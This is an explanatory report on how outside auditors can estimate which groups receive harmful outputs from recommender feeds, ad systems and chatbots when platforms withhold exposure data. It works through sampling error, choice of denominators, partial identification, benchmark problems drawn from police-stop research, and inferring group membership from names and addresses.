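# Estimating which groups AI systems harm when platforms hide who was exposed

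## Why outsiders cannot see who receives harmful AI outputs

AI systems select or write what each person sees in social media feeds, online ads and chatbots, and some of that output is harmful. A feed may recommend videos that promote extreme dieting, an ad may lead to a fraudulent loan, or a chatbot may give a voter the wrong registration deadline. Auditing exposure means estimating how such outputs are distributed across groups, for instance by age, ethnicity, language or place. The companies that run the systems could often count this from their own records, but they rarely let outsiders do so. Regulators, academics, journalists and campaign groups therefore work from partial evidence, using methods drawn heavily from survey research and epidemiology.

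### How an exposure arises

The basic unit is an exposure, which is one person receiving one output of an AI system. How the output reaches the person depends on the system.

In a recommender feed, such as TikTok's For You page, the software first collects a pool of candidate posts. A model then predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or share each one, and the software puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Each post shown on the screen is one exposure. What the user does next affects later predictions, so two people who opened accounts on the same day may have quite different feeds a week later.

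An advertiser writes an ad, picks an audience and sets a budget. Each time someone in that audience opens a page, the platform automatically runs an auction among the ads competing for the space. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on a model's prediction of how that person will respond. The model's predictions therefore affect who within the audience sees the ad. A fraudster's investment ad that targets all adults can end up mostly in front of pensioners, even if no one chose to target them.

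A chatbot generates each answer when the user asks, partly at random, rather than choosing from a stock of finished posts. The text depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, anything the service has stored about the user, the company's standing instructions to the model, and often web search results. Each answer is one exposure. Afterwards it exists in two places, the user's chat history and the company's logs.

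### An error rate without voters

A test of chatbots can measure harmful outputs without showing who received them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested the free default models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It put fifteen ordinary voter questions for each of ten states to every model, once in English and once in Spanish, and graded the answers against official sources. Of the 900 English answers, 29 percent fell short. Most of these left out something a voter might need, and the rest gave old rules or were wrong. Two answers placed Election Day on November 4, a day late. In Spanish, 45 percent fell short.

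These figures measure chatbot outputs, not the number of voters harmed. The 29 percent is a harmful share, the fraction of outputs that are harmful under a stated definition. It weights every chatbot and state equally, but voters are not spread evenly across them. On the same English questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short 11 percent of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 39 percent, so the figure for voters could lie anywhere between the two, depending on which chatbots they use. The Spanish result suggests worse service for people who ask in Spanish, but the number of people harmed also depends on how many of them ask, how often, in which states and about what.

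The test also did not reproduce what a particular voter would have seen. The researchers sent each question without an account or any earlier conversation, and for five of the six models they used the developers' interface instead of the app. A larger test does not solve this. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides at addresses in every US county. Its journalists found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides, including a Missouri Senate race that does not exist. But an address is only a place where a voter might live, and at roughly one guide per county, a county with a few thousand residents counts as much as Los Angeles County.

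People exposed to a harmful output are also not necessarily harmed by it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that around one in eight UK voters had used chatbots around election time, and that people who looked up political issues this way learned about as much as people who used search engines. Chatbots can give some voters a wrong deadline and still leave users better informed overall. An exposure audit can only show who received the wrong deadline. Finding out whether an exposure caused anyone to lose a vote, money or health requires separate evidence.

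### Why the records stay out of reach

Personalisation is the most basic obstacle. Researchers can study a newspaper page from one copy because every reader gets the same page, but a personalised system shows them only their own version. How far chatbot answers differ between people is still unsettled. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reported on a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

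Chat logs are also private, and for good reason, since people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages. Because of that privacy, serious cases come to light by accident. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that advised his family's lawyers, points out that the public knows how those conversations developed only because the family sued and the court filings quoted them. Some patterns in the filings emerged over many sessions, so a tester who asked a single question would have missed them.

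Companies have commercial and legal reasons to withhold data too. Privacy law limits what they may share, and they can cite it even when anonymised data would be enough. Rachelle Faust and Daniel Arnaudo, quoted in *Enabling Researchers is a Moral Imperative* (Schmudde, 2026), argue that platforms see independent access as a cost that brings little benefit and may expose damaging information. Meta recently agreed, subject to court approval, to a multi-billion-dollar settlement of claims that its products harmed young users (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A company facing such claims has little incentive to compile and share records of which teenagers saw what.

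Regulators with legal powers also meet resistance. Hutchinson (2026), in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*, reports that Meta, TikTok and X are challenging requests for detailed content moderation figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Independent researchers have no such powers, and in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72 percent of the AI researchers surveyed named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. That figure is probably higher than it would be among researchers at large, because the Coalition campaigns for access and surveyed its own members.

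Public tools that outsiders relied on have closed. In 2023, Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API, an interface through which programs could request its data. The following year, Meta shut CrowdTangle, which journalists had used to follow how posts spread across Facebook and Instagram. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* covers attempts to build a substitute. A UK taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

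Meta and TikTok now offer research interfaces, partly because Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to open data to researchers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked how much of a real feed these interfaces contain. They ran two sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers operate to stand in for users, and saved over 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended to them during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. Through the official interfaces, they could retrieve about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts.

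Part of the Instagram gap came from a rule that gave full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5 percent of the same posts. Deletion is harder to fix. A few weeks after the TikTok collection, 79 percent of the non-political posts were still online, compared with 54 percent of the political ones. This is a problem for auditors because the posts that moderators remove for breaking the rules are often the ones they need to study.

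Even a complete archive would not show who received harmful AI outputs. CrowdTangle and its successors provide data about posts, and a post's view count does not reveal who saw it.

### Who needs the estimate

To judge whether a platform has dealt with harm, regulators need to know who is harmed. When a company introduces time limits for teenagers or a new content filter, someone outside the company has to be able to find out whether it worked, and for whom. Courts need estimates of harm to decide how many people belong in a claim and what they are owed. Groups who suspect that a system treats them worse need estimates because a company can always describe individual stories as exceptions. Companies need these estimates too, and sometimes make them.

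One such internal estimate also shows why an average over all users is a poor guide. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts each had seen over three months. Posts adjacent to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. Reuters reported the finding from an internal document in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), and the figures here come from 段's account of that story for the Taiwanese news site cnyes.

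If each teenager counts equally, the average is about 4.7 percent. A company could truthfully publish that figure without revealing that the rate for one teenager in five was more than three times the rate for the rest. Meta's researchers stressed that they had found a correlation, and that some of these teenagers may have gone looking for the posts. That matters a lot for deciding who is to blame, but it doesn't change who received the posts or how many they received.

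### Sampling and its errors

Most of the evidence outsiders can gather covers a small part of an AI system's output.

An invented video app has one million users, of whom 100,000 belong to group A, an ethnic minority, and 900,000 to group B. Videos promoting fraudulent loans make up 6 percent of the app's recommendations to group A and 2 percent of those to group B, but no outsider knows this. If every user receives the same number of videos, the average across the app is 2.4 percent. The average would be the same if group A's figure were 24 percent and group B's were zero.

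An auditor cannot check every video, so they take a **sample**, a smaller set that stands in for the whole. In a random sample, every video has the same chance of being selected. Suppose the auditor randomly selects 400 of the videos group A received and 400 of those group B received, and finds 24 loan scams in group A's sample and 8 in group B's. Another draw would give slightly different counts.

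A **confidence interval** expresses that uncertainty as a range. The method used to calculate the usual 95 percent interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. Here the interval is about 4 to 9 percent for group A and about 1 to 4 percent for group B.

Small samples give very wide confidence intervals. In *Scary Feeds*, a test of Instagram's protections for teenagers by the campaign group Accountable Tech, all five new test accounts received recommendations of sensitive content. The five were not a random sample of teen accounts, but even if they had been, the confidence interval for the proportion of accounts with the same experience would run from about 48 percent to 100 percent. Although the test is good evidence that the protections can fail, it is weak evidence of how often they do.

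**Statistical power** is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. With 400 videos per group, an auditor of the invented app would find a statistically significant gap in roughly four audits out of five. With 50 per group, the auditor would find one in fewer than one audit out of five, and a company could then cite an audit that missed the gap as proof that no gap exists.

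**Selection bias** arises when the people or cases in a study differ from those outside it. Suppose a quarter of group A's users have searched the app for loans, and 12 percent of the videos they receive are scams, compared with 4 percent for the rest of the group. The true average is 6 percent. An auditor asks for volunteers to share their viewing records, and people who have searched for loans are more willing to help because they have seen more scams. If they make up half of the volunteers, the records will show 8 percent. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the auditor more confident in that figure without correcting it.

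The election study's design introduces this sort of bias. Its researchers chose states partly because voting rules there had recently changed, which makes errors more likely, and they warn against treating the results as typical of the country.

### Four sources of evidence

An outsider can draw on four kinds of evidence, and each has a different blind spot.

| Source | What it sees | What it misses |
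|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets: accounts or sessions that a researcher runs in place of users | Exactly what the system delivered to an account whose settings and behaviour the researcher controls, including posts that later vanish | Real people's histories and habits, and how many users resemble the test account |
| Donated records: copies of their own data that users choose to share | What real people received, sometimes over months or years | Everyone who does not volunteer, and anything the platform leaves out of the copy |
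| Complaints: reports to companies, regulators, courts or public databases | Harms that somebody noticed, often with detail about the consequences | Harms that nobody noticed or reported, and the number of exposures behind them |
| Platform records: the company's own logs | Potentially every exposure of every user | Traits the company never recorded, such as ethnicity, and whatever it declines to release |

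## Choosing the quantity to estimate and bounding what is missing

The loan-scam example assumed that every user of the video app received the same number of videos. In practice some groups use a service much more than others, so a group can see more scams even if scams make up a smaller share of its videos. An auditor has to decide which quantity to estimate before collecting data, because the choice can reverse the answer and some quantities depend on information that only the company holds.

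### Usage, harmful share and number of users

Three numbers determine how many harmful outputs reach a group: its usage, meaning the outputs each person receives in a stated period, its harmful share, and how many users it has. They combine as follows:

*Harmful exposures per person = usage × harmful share*

*Group total = harmful exposures per person × number of users*

A larger version of the invented app has ten million users, with 2 million in group A, the ethnic minority, and 8 million in group B, everyone else. The harmful outputs are again videos promoting fraudulent loans.

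| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 8 million | 0.25 |
| Videos per person per month (usage) | 600 | 200 | 3 |
| Harmful share | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.5 |
| Harmful exposures per person per month | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Group total per month | 1.2 million | 3.2 million | 0.375 |

Group A's risk per video is half of group B's. Its risk per person is one and a half times group B's, because its members receive three times as many videos. Group B receives far more scams in total because it has four times as many users. The example assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. In practice, the auditor may need a proxy label, which is a guess based on something like a name or an address.

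The harmful share in the formula is the share of all the group's videos that are harmful, not the average of its members' individual shares. Suppose half of group A receive 1,000 videos a month, of which 0.11 percent are scams, and the other half receive 200, of which 0.05 percent are scams. The heavy users see 1.1 scams a month and the light users 0.1, an average of 0.6. An auditor who averages the two shares gets 0.08 percent, multiplies it by the average of 600 videos and reports 0.48. This estimate is too low because it gives light users half the weight, although they receive only a sixth of the videos.

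### Which denominator suits which question

A rate per output describes how the system performs each time someone uses it. It suits a regulator comparing two versions of a recommender, or an auditor checking whether a chatbot answers worse in Spanish than in English. It needs no usage data, so outsiders can often estimate it before other quantities.

Rates per person measure the risk to individuals, so they are the right basis for claiming that one group is worse off than another. A person who sees three scams a month is no safer because they also saw thousands of harmless videos. Totals matter to whoever has to deal with the consequences, such as a consumer agency planning a helpline or a court setting up a compensation fund, who would need to know that group B accounts for 73 percent of the exposures.

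All three figures are true, so people can report only the one that suits them. The company could announce that its recommendations are twice as safe for group A. A campaign group could reply that members of group A see 50 percent more scams. A reader who sees either claim without its denominator cannot tell that the two are compatible.

The per-output rate has another weakness when the system influences usage, as recommender feeds do. If the app sent every member of group A another 600 harmless videos a month, the group's harmful share would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 percent, even though its members would see as many scams as before.

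The per-person rate is an average, so it can hide exposure that is concentrated in a few people. A rate of 0.6 scams per person per month could mean that six people in ten see one scam each, or that one person in a hundred sees sixty. Where repeated exposure causes the harm, as it may with videos about extreme dieting, an auditor should also report how many people exceed a stated number of exposures.

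### When usage is unknown

Suppose the company does not publish how many videos each group receives. An auditor concludes from surveys of screen time that the average is between 300 and 700 videos a month in group A and between 150 and 250 in group B. If the auditor knows the harmful shares exactly, group A's members see between 0.3 and 0.7 scams a month on average, and group B's see between 0.3 and 0.5. The disparity ratio is then at least 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and at most 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, so group A could see 40 percent fewer scams than group B or more than twice as many.

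The same ranges are enough to compare totals. Group A receives between 0.6 and 1.4 million scams a month and group B between 2.4 and 4 million, so group B's total is higher whatever the true usage. Group A's harmful share is half of group B's, so its members are worse off only if they receive more than twice as many videos as group B's members. The auditor can next check whether they do, without knowing either group's exact usage.

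Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reviews the theory, which he began to formalise in 1989, and distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from sampling error. A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but the range from 0.6 to 2.33 would stay the same however many more videos the auditor checked, because the auditor still wouldn't know how many videos people receive. An audit therefore has to report both kinds of uncertainty. Here, sampling error in the harmful shares would widen the range further.

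Better data or further assumptions can narrow the range. But conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. An auditor can account for this by adding assumptions one at a time and publishing the result at each step.

| Assumption added to those above it | Disparity ratio per person | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
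| None beyond the usage ranges | 0.6 to 2.33 | The surveys missed the heaviest users |
| The company's published average of 280 videos per user is right | 0.8 to 2.0 | The company also counts videos that users skipped |
| Phone-network data that put group A's usage at 500 to 900 describe the same people as the surveys | 1.11 to 2.0 | The network's customers use their phones more than other people |
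| Both groups misjudge their screen time in the same proportion | 1.5 | One group overstates it more than the other |

Group A makes up a fifth of the users, so a fifth of its average usage plus four-fifths of group B's must equal the company's published average of 280. Both extreme cases above imply an average of 260, so the published figure rules them out. In the most favourable remaining case for group A, its users average 400 videos and group B's average 250. In the least favourable, the averages are 700 and 175.

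The phone-network data narrow the range to between 500 and 700, because if two sources describe the same quantity, it must lie where their ranges overlap. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose patients have survival probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the probability is the same for all three sets of patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, sets neither end of that result, so an auditor should not discard a source merely because its range is wide.

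At this stage the auditor can say that group A is worse off per person, based on assumptions that others can check. The last row gives a single number but requires stronger assumptions. Suppose group A reports three times as much screen time as group B. If both groups misjudge their screen time in the same proportion, the ratio is exactly 1.5. But if group A overstates its screen time by half while group B reports accurately, the true usage ratio is 2 and the disparity disappears. The survey can't show which is true.

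### When some outputs are missing

Harmful share can be uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the auditor draws a random sample of group A's videos, a tenth of them disappear before anyone can check them, and 0.10 percent of the rest are scams. The true share is 0.09 percent if none of the missing videos was a scam and 10.09 percent if all of them were. Manski shows that the width of such a worst-case range always equals the fraction of the data missing. In Bekavac and Mayer's study, 46 percent of the political TikTok posts had disappeared within weeks, so the range for those posts would be 46 percentage points wide.

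Researchers commonly avoid the problem by assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. In the example, this assumption gives a harmful share of 0.10 percent. Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially weak on platforms, where moderators remove posts because they are harmful.

Weaker assumptions can still help a lot. The auditor might assume that the missing videos were scams at least as often as the remaining ones, and use the platform's published removal statistics to assume that no more than 2 percent of the missing videos were scams. The harmful share then lies between 0.10 and 0.29 percent. This is still a wide range for a ratio, but it rests on two assumptions that the platform could dispute with evidence, instead of a guess about every missing video.

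Worst-case ranges have long had critics. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. The objection is fair for rare harms. If a tenth of the data is missing, the range will be far wider than the rate of a harm that affects one video in a thousand. Manski replies that a wide range shows researchers how little their data establish, and that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can at least agree on the range. In an audit, a company can also widen the range by withholding its usage figures, then cite the width as proof that the auditor found nothing. The auditor should name the missing figure that causes most of the uncertainty and say who holds it.

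A regulator can also act on a range without choosing one value inside it. Suppose it can pay for a filter that removes every loan scam, but only for 100,000 people in one of the two groups. It knows only the original ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 scams a month per member of group A and 0.3 to 0.5 per member of group B. If it chooses group A, it could prevent up to 20,000 fewer exposures a month than if it had chosen group B. If it chooses group B, the shortfall could reach 40,000. Minimax regret, the rule Manski favours, selects the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. Here that is group A, even though the regulator doesn't know which group sees more scams.

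### The benchmark problem in police stops

Researchers who study racial bias in police stops have lacked a denominator for decades. Police forces record the people they stop, but usually not the people officers saw and let pass. To turn stops into a rate, researchers need a benchmark, an estimate of the population at risk of being stopped. *Methods for Assessing Racially Biased Policing* lists many benchmarks that researchers have tried, including census figures, driving licences, arrests, red-light cameras and drivers who were not at fault in crashes.

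The choice of benchmark can decide the result. In *Analysis of Racial Disparities in the New York Police Department's Stop, Question, and Frisk Practices*, the American research institute RAND concluded that findings were so sensitive to the benchmark that analyses using any available one were questionable. Census figures don't account for differences in how often people commit crimes, and RAND found serious pitfalls even in the more promising descriptions of crime suspects. Ratcliffe and Hyland (2025), in *Police stops and naïve denominators*, also criticise comparisons with a city's whole population, because crime and policing are unevenly spread. The police chiefs' association IACP promotes their argument to its members. But past discrimination in stops and arrests affects arrest figures, so dividing by them can hide the bias that the researcher is looking for.

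Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, addressed one part of the problem, that people do not spend all day where they live. They used anonymised phone data from New York to estimate how much time residents of each police precinct spend in the others, and from that the racial mix of the people actually present. Suppose half of the people stopped in a precinct are Black and half are white. If 10 percent of residents are Black and the rest are white, Black people appear nine times as likely as white people to be stopped. If 30 percent of the people on the streets are Black and the rest are white, they appear only 2.3 times as likely. In the real data, replacing census figures with phone data changed the estimates drastically, although Huang and colleagues still found large racial bias.

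An auditor who counts a group's registered users knows how many people are in the group but not how often they encounter the system. A police researcher with a census has the same problem, because a census doesn't record how often people encounter officers.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that a missing denominator can also distort comparisons among people who appear in the records. They examined the use of force in about 5 million New York stops between 2003 and 2013. Earlier work had compared how often officers used force against the minority and white civilians they stopped. If officers stop white people only for serious offences but stop minority people for trivial ones, the two sets of stops are not alike, and the comparison understates the bias.

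The size of the distortion depends on what fraction of minority stops would not have happened had the person been white. Suppose police stop 100 minority civilians and use force against 24, and stop 100 white civilians and use force against 22. The simple comparison attributes two of the 24 cases to discrimination. But if 32 of the minority civilians would not have been stopped had they been white, only 68 stops would remain, and at the white rate of 22 percent, about 15 of those would have involved force. Discrimination then accounts for about nine of the 24 cases.

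Stop records alone are compatible with almost any value for that fraction, so Knox and colleagues calculated a range for the effect of race at each possible value. Two outside studies using different methods implied fractions of about 32 percent and at least 34 percent. Using the lower value, they estimated that 39 percent of the recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, compared with 10 percent under the simple method.

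These results depend on officers recording every use of force and not stopping white people in circumstances where they would let minority people pass. They also depend on a stronger assumption, that officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances once time, place and other recorded details are taken into account. Without it, the range is too wide to be informative. An exposure audit is easier because it has to estimate only how many harmful outputs each group received, not whether group membership was the cause.

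Under the same assumptions, Knox and colleagues could estimate the overall effect of race as a single number instead of a range if they also knew how many minority civilians and how many white civilians officers encounter in each set of circumstances. They doubted that population figures could replace these counts, because police often stop people who live elsewhere, and suggested using highway cameras to count passing cars.

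*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) measures exposure directly. The study used 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to determine how fast each was driving, whether or not an officer stopped them. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Platform logs could similarly provide a direct measure of people's use of AI systems.

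### Deciding what counts as harm

Every figure so far depends on a definition of harm, and changing the definition can matter more than any missing data. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election test, counting only answers that gave the wrong date for Election Day as failures would have cut the failure rate for English answers from 29 percent to 0.2 percent.

The same problem arises within a single definition when harms differ in severity. Suppose a third of the scams that group A sees are severe, such as loans that take a borrower's home, compared with three-quarters of those that group B sees. Members of group A then see 0.2 severe and 0.4 milder scams a month, and members of group B see 0.3 severe and 0.1 milder. Group B is worse off if the auditor counts only severe scams. If the auditor counts both kinds, the groups are equally harmed when one severe scam counts as three milder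 ones. Group A is worse off at any lower weight, and group B at any higher one. The right weight is a judgement about how bad the harms are, so data cannot supply it. The auditor can publish the weight at which the answer changes and let readers apply their own.

Someone also has to decide which harms go on the list. Platforms' own rules are convenient, but they leave out harms that the company has not recognised or would rather not count. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, asked 16 queer people at a machine-learning conference to examine four types of system, including a chatbot that sells advertising based on what users tell it. One harm they identified was a casino promotion shown to someone who had disclosed a gambling problem, which a reviewer looking at the promotion alone might miss. The participants also asked whose norms decide which images a moderation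 system treats as sexually explicit.

This is evidence that affected people can add to an auditor's list, but it does not show that they find harms a technical audit would miss, because Pranav and colleagues ran no technical audit for comparison. The participants also came from one conference, had backgrounds in AI, and spent only 30 minutes on the analysis.

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, questions whether an auditor can define harm for a whole group. Two people of the same ethnicity may read the same chatbot answer differently because of their income or experience, and only one may feel demeaned by it. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's suggestions of dishes from their own culture may also later see them as stereotyping. Cha would let users say during a conversation what harms them and revise it later, but warns that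 people from marginalised groups could end up doing most of that work. The argument does not cover slurs and openly abusive content, which people broadly agree are harmful.

The objection is strong against treating a group's average as each member's experience, but weaker against fixed definitions. A disparity ratio compares two groups' counts, so it is meaningless if the auditor counted their harms under different rules. Cha accepts that disagreement and change make harm difficult to measure cleanly. A fixed definition can still take account of the recipient, as in "a gambling advertisement shown to someone who has told the system about a gambling problem." If opinion shifts between two audits, the auditor can apply both the old and the new rule to the second audit to avoid mistaking a change in the definition for a change in the system.

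Disagreement within a group can also be turned into a range. Suppose the auditor now studies dieting videos instead of loan scams, and asks five members of each group to judge the videos their own group received. All five call 0.05 percent of group A's videos harmful, at least three call 0.10 percent harmful, and at least one calls 0.20 percent harmful. For group B the figures are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 percent. If usage is 600 videos per person in group A and 200 in group B, the per-person disparity ratio of A to B is 1.0 when the judges must be unanimous, 1.5 when a majority is enough, and 2.4 when one objection is enough. The judges' disagreement makes the size of the gap uncertain, but group A is not better off under any of these rules.

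## Assigning people to groups when membership was not recorded

The comparison of groups A and B assumed that the auditor knew who belonged to each. Platforms often hold a user's stated age and language setting but seldom their ethnicity. When group membership is not recorded, the auditor has to ask people or guess, and wrong guesses can make a true disparity appear smaller, larger or reversed.

### Where labels come from

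| Source of the label | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Self-report | Some people decline to answer, and some answer falsely, such as children who enter an adult's birth date |
| Attributes the platform infers | They follow behaviour, so the system may label a man who watches make-up videos as a woman |
| Names | Marriage, adoption and migration separate names from ethnicity, and several groups share many names |
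| Addresses | They describe a person's neighbours and reveal little in mixed areas |
| Language | It misses minority members who use the majority language, and includes outsiders who use the minority one |
| Age estimates from faces or behaviour | They are least reliable near a cut-off, where the difference between 17 and 18 matters most |

Self-report is the usual standard for checking the other labels, because ethnicity and gender depend partly on how people identify themselves. But an auditor sometimes wants to know how a system responds to the label itself, such as a user's name. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* tested whether the chatbot answers differently when the user's name changes, though it still linked names to two genders and four ethnic groups based on common US usage.

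Researchers who run test accounts choose the accounts' attributes themselves, so guessing is a problem only with real people.

### Ethnicity from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each ethnic group from their surname and where they live. Researchers and regulators in the United States use it widely. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), for example, applies it to voters in Los Angeles, because California does not record race at registration. The formula is:

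*P(group, given surname and place) is proportional to P(group, given surname) × P(place, given group)*

In this example with invented figures, a person called Lee lives in a census tract, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for its counts. The tract has 400 Asian, 600 white and 3,000 Black residents. For simplicity, the country has only these three groups, with 20 million Asian, 200 million white and 40 million Black residents.

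| Step | Asian | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the ethnic mix of people called Lee | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2. Find how many of each million group members live in the tract | 20 | 3 | 75 |
| 3. Multiply step 1 by step 2 | 8 | 1.2 | 15 |
| 4. Divide by the total of 24.2 | 33% | 5% | 62% |

Based on surname alone, Lee was twice as likely to be Asian as Black, but adding the address reverses that. Step 2 uses the share of each group that lives in the tract, not the tract's ethnic mix, because the surname figures already account for each group's national size.

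BISG assumes that within an ethnic group, surname and place are unrelated. If Asian people called Lee tend to live in different areas from other Asian people, the probabilities will be wrong. BIFSG, an extension that adds first names, makes the same assumption about them. BISG is also weaker for surnames missing from the census list, because it starts from a generic ethnic mix for them. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) proposes replacing that mix with a prediction from a model trained on the names that do appear.

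Married women are particularly hard to classify, since a woman who takes her husband's surname may then have a name associated with another ethnic group. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the chance that BISG assigns a woman to her own group, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women in the group.

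### Gender from first names in ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's own records, but the company does not collect users' gender. The researchers therefore matched first names to several lists. One was the US Social Security Administration's ranking of baby names, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025). In the data series that OpenAI has since published, a name counts as masculine or feminine only if more than 95 percent of its holders have that gender, and the analysis leaves out users with other names.

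About 80 percent of weekly ChatGPT users had typically masculine names in the first months after its launch in November 2022. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that feminine names made up 37 percent of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52 percent by July 2025. The economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) quotes the paper's finding that users with feminine names were relatively more likely to ask for help with writing and practical guidance, and users with masculine names for technical help.

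The 52 percent figure covers only people whose names the researchers could classify. If they could not classify a fifth of users, women's share of all users could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent, even if every classification were correct. The name Andrea is typical of women in the United States and of men in Italy, so a worldwide list has to drop it or misclassify many people. The method also cannot identify non-binary people, and the study excluded minors and business accounts.

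Estimates of change over time are more reliable than estimates of the level in any one month, but only if the same kinds of people go unclassified each time. ChatGPT grew faster in lower-income countries, so if the name lists cover names there less well, the classified users will become less representative of all users each year.

### How wrong labels change the ratio

In the running example, 2 million people in group A see an average of 0.6 scams a month and 8 million in group B see 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose the auditor labels 80 percent of each group correctly, and the errors are unrelated to exposure. The people labelled A then include 1.6 million members of A and, because B is four times as large, 1.6 million members of B. They average 0.50 scams, halfway between the two groups. Only 6 percent of the people labelled B belong to A, so they average 0.41. The estimated ratio is therefore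 about 1.2 instead of 1.5.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this. Half of the people labelled A are members of A, as are 6 percent of those labelled B. These shares give two equations for the two unknown averages, and solving them gives the true averages, 0.6 and 0.4. The error rates have to come from a sample of users who report their own ethnicity.

If the labelling errors are related to exposure, they can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the auditor labels people by address and fraudsters target the neighbourhoods where group A is concentrated. The auditor mislabels the members of B who live there, who see an average of 0.8 scams each, while the rest of B see 0.3. Members of A who live elsewhere see 0.2, and the rest of A see 0.7. Each group's true average is unchanged, but the auditor estimates a ratio of 2.55.

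Now suppose the label is the app's language setting and most scams are in the majority language. Members of A who use the majority language see 0.8 scams on average but are labeled B, while the rest of A see 0.55. Members of B who use the minority language see 0.2 and are labeled A, while the rest of B see 0.45. Group A now appears to see fewer scams than group B.

| Errors in the label | Average, labelled A | Average, labelled B | Apparent ratio | Ratio after the correction |
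|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to exposure | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| Address label, scams target places | 0.75 | 0.29 | 2.55 | 5.43 |
| Language label, scams in majority language | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The correction makes both of the related cases worse because it assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their group. All three labels are equally accurate, so readers cannot tell which case applies if an auditor reports only that a label is 80 percent accurate. The auditor should also ask the sample of self-reporting users about their exposure, and compare those the label gets wrong with those it gets right. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on inferring race in lending, cites a study by Greenwald and colleagues in which errors of this kind biased measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43 percent.

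### Thresholds and weights

The auditor has to turn BISG's probabilities into a comparison between groups, commonly by setting a threshold. With a 50 percent threshold, Lee counts as Black, and with an 80 percent threshold, the auditor drops Lee from the analysis. The alternative is to weight each person's exposures by their probabilities, so that Lee's count 62 percent towards the Black average, 33 percent towards the Asian average and 5 percent towards the white average.

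*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each method goes wrong. It responds to a dispute over car loans. US lenders are not allowed to require applicants for car loans to state their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a case against Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics said BISG overstated disparities.

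In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70 percent for the advantaged group and 30 percent for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. A 50 percent threshold assigns everyone in each neighbourhood to its majority group, so the estimated gap is 100 points. Weighting gives the correct 40, because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. In another example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true gap is then 10 points, but the threshold gives 46 and weighting gives 18.

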